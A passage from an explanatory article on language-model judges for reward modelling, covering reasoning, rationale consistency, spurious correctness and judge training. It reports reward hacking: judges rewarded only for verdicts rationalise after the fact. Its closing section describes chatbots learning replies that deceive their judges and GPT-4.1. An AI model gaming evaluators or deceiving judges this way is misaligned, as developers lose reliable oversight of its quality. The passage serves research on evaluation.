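| 4B, reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| 4B, thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |
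| 0.6B, no thinking | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 52.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% | 62.0% | 2.2 |

Thinking helped the 4-billion-parameter judge most on reasoning and hard chat, and it beat prompts that used much more compute. On safety, a rubric worked better than thinking. Whether a refusal is too cautious depends on someone else's policy, which a judge can't work out by thinking. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking.

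The 4-billion-parameter judge was also more consistent with thinking. It kept its verdict after a swap on 91.3% of pairs with thinking and 83.4% without. When the wrong answer was made longer, it kept its verdict on 83.5% of pairs with thinking and 73.9% without.

The 1.8 in the table is based on arithmetic operations, so it doesn't show how much time reasoning adds. Reasoning is slow because a model has to write it one token at a time, whereas it can read a prompt's tokens in parallel. On Subramanian's laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict with reasoning, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds.

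The kind of reasoning also affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Mix-GRM on the same number of examples with different rationales. One version considered many criteria, such as clarity and tone, while another solved the problem before judging. Compared with a version trained on ordinary rationales, the many-criteria version was more accurate on questions of preference (69.3% against 68.2%) but less accurate on questions of correctness (70.2% against 72.2%). The version that solved the problem first was less accurate on preference (65.9%) but more accurate on correctness (72.8%).

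After reinforcement learning, the version that solved the problem first no longer trailed the version with many criteria on preference (both scored 71.0%), and it was still 6.2 points ahead on correctness. Adding more criteria evidently doesn't make up for not checking the answer.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's reasons

None of these results shows that the judges' reasons are good. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons of 19 language models with those that human raters had given for their preferences in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 broke each human explanation into separate points, and the team kept the response pairs that had three to seven.

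Each judge had to list five reasons. Another model compared every human reason with every reason from the judge and gave each combination a score from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. The method then pairs the reasons off so that the total score is as high as possible, using each reason at most once. For one pair of answers,

rationale consistency = total matching score / number of human reasons,

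and a judge's overall figure is the average over all pairs. The one-to-one rule keeps a vague reason, such as "B follows the instructions better", from matching several specific ones.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips that tell people to play in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three under the heading "Under 100 Characters", with labels and emoji. The human rater preferred B and gave four reasons:

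- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A exceeds 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were that B's heading mentions the limit and that B has emoji and clear labels. It didn't check whether either answer kept to the limit. None of its reasons matched, so its rationale consistency was 0. The larger o3 chose B too, and identified that A breaks the limit and doesn't include the word "Tips", and that B omits the advance play. It matched three of the four reasons and scored 0.75.

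o3-mini's heading test would fail as soon as an answer claimed to be under the limit and wasn't. A's first slogan really is too long, at 119 characters.

The best models scored only around 0.4 on average. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the right answer about equally often.

These scores understate how sensible the reasons are. A judge that gives five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, or 0.71. People who agree on a winner may also disagree about why. The user in the example didn't say whether the limit counted characters or words, and a rater who read it as words would not have faulted A's length. Wang and colleagues don't report how well one person's reasons match another's, so we can't tell how far 0.4 is from human performance. The differences between judges are more informative, and they hardly changed when a different model did the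 matching.

### Missing the decisive reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding test in *R-Align*. A judge's rationale passes if it identifies the main reason for the preference, even if it misses others. They measure spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationales fail this test. The table gives their results on HelpSteer3.

| Model | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Spurious, no thinking | Spurious, thinking |
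|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 76.0% | 20.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 79.9% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 77.5% | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 34.9% |

Thinking improved the reasons that three models gave, but DeepSeek's got worse, both on this test set and on the other two. Thinking had little effect on accuracy, and GPT-5 became slightly less accurate while giving better reasons.

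Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' rationales matched them. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness, 5.6%, but a model's rationales are likely to match reasons it wrote itself. Some verdicts counted as spurious may be sound, because a judge could give a valid reason that differs from the reference.

Checks on answers based on a supplied document gave a similar picture, with judges often choosing the right answer under the wrong criterion.

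### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A rationale can be sensible and still not explain the verdict. The judge may favour one response from the start and then write whatever supports it.

One way to test whether a judge's explanation reflects how it reached its verdict is to change something irrelevant and read the new explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed metadata labels and found that judges often rationalised the new ones. The work covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. The judge that marked a correct database move as a failure because of a false expert note is a clearer case of a mismatch between reasons and verdict.

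Training can further weaken the link between a judge's reasons and its verdicts. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. This would be expected if the judge picked a winner first and justified it afterwards. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

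The final method multiplies the two rewards, so a wrong verdict gets a reward of zero and a right one gets a higher reward if its reasons match. Matching reasons also count for more near the top of the judge's list. Suppose the human rater gave three reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match. The share of the judge's reasons that match is 1/1 after the first and 2/3 after the third. Adding these shares and dividing by the number of human reasons gives a reward of (1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56. If the second and third match instead, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.39.

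### Training a judge to use the relevant differences

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, try to make the verdict follow from the differences that matter. Their judge, RightDiff, writes its judgement in four stages:

1. It lists the differences between the answers and labels each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them.
2. It turns the material differences into a rubric for this pair.
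3. It compares the answers on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names a winner.

In the advertisements, the missing product name and the overlong slogans matter, but the emoji do not. A judge using the rubric would check whether each slogan names Tips, stays under 100 characters and mentions playing in advance. B wins on the first two and A on the third, so the judge still has to decide which failures are worse.

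A much larger model produced the training examples by going through the same stages. It had only the request and the list of differences when it wrote the rubric, which made it harder to invent criteria for an answer it already preferred. The team discarded examples with the wrong winner or with quotations that weren't in the answers.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward was again the correctness of the verdict multiplied by how well the judge's points matched the larger model's reference points. The method checks only as many points as the reference contains, so if the reference has four and the judge lists ten, it checks the first four. If three of those match fully and the verdict is right, the reward is 0.75.

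The table shows what happened with Qwen3-8B when the team changed the reward.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Rewards added, not multiplied | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| No limit on the number of points | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
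| No one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict improved accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often the more elaborate one. The full method did better than verdict-only reward on both, with most of its advantage on RM-Bench. This fits the idea that the judge rewarded only for its verdict had learned to rely on style. All the versions use the four stages, so the table shows the effect of the reward rather than the format. On HelpSteer3, an untrained model that only followed the format was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for RightDiff.

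F/S-RM, which also uses Qwen3-8B, did better than RightDiff on both test sets. Chen and colleagues call RightDiff's results state of the art, but they compare it with old judges such as GPT-4o. The ablations are more valuable than the ranking, but their reference points came from another language model, so the judge may have learned that model's priorities instead of people's.

### When wrong reasons matter

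A right verdict for a wrong reason does no harm when an evaluator only counts wins on familiar kinds of answers, but it can in training, where the chatbot keeps producing new ones. The chatbot doesn't receive the judge's reasons, but they can indicate which of the new answers the judge will prefer.

Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Answer A is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, while answer B is cold and clinical. The judge rightly chooses A, but because of the list. If the list did decide the verdict, a chatbot could earn the same reward with cold advice in bullet points.

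One study compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost the same accuracy on three test sets. But on HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM's had unsound reasons. The study then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward rose in both cases, but the chatbot trained with Qwen kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM got much worse.

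Across all seven judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.366 with the quality of the resulting chatbots. The share of pairs for which a judge gave both the right verdict and sound reasons correlated at 0.947. However, RRM-32B accounts for most of that difference. Without it, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.81 and 0.90. The combined measure still predicts chatbot quality slightly better, but six judges are too few to be sure.

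Experiments that train the judge on its reasons give more direct evidence of what written reasoning adds. Chatbots trained with the two R-Align judges averaged 59.7 and 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for chatbots trained with judges of the same sizes that had learned only from verdicts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the judge's reasons raised a chatbot's creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. RightDiff's advantage over an ordinary scalar model was smaller. A chatbot trained on RightDiff's preferences scored 56.4% on Arena-Hard, compared with 55.1% for one trained with a Skywork scalar model.

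Better reasons also seem to help with new kinds of task. Wang and colleagues trained their judges on HelpSteer3 and tested them on JudgeBench. Adding the reward for reasons raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The improvement in the reasons themselves transferred less well, since rationale consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing.

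Part of the gain may come from a more informative reward. If only the verdict is rewarded, all correct judgements of a pair get the same reward, so the model can't learn which of them was better. Scoring the reasons gives them different rewards. Rewarding correct judgements according to some other measure of quality would show how much the human reasons contribute.

Reasoning can also make a judge more useful for training even when it barely changes the judge's test results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Afterwards, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the larger model about equally. But chatbots trained with the non-reasoning judges soon earned higher rewards from those judges and lower ratings from the larger model. Chatbots trained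 with the reasoning judges were rated highly by both their judges and the larger model.

The chatbots earned those high ratings by learning to write replies that deceived the judges. The replies also deceived GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a higher win rate than much stronger models achieved. Liu and colleagues found the deception by reading the replies, and developers can't leave that check to another judge.
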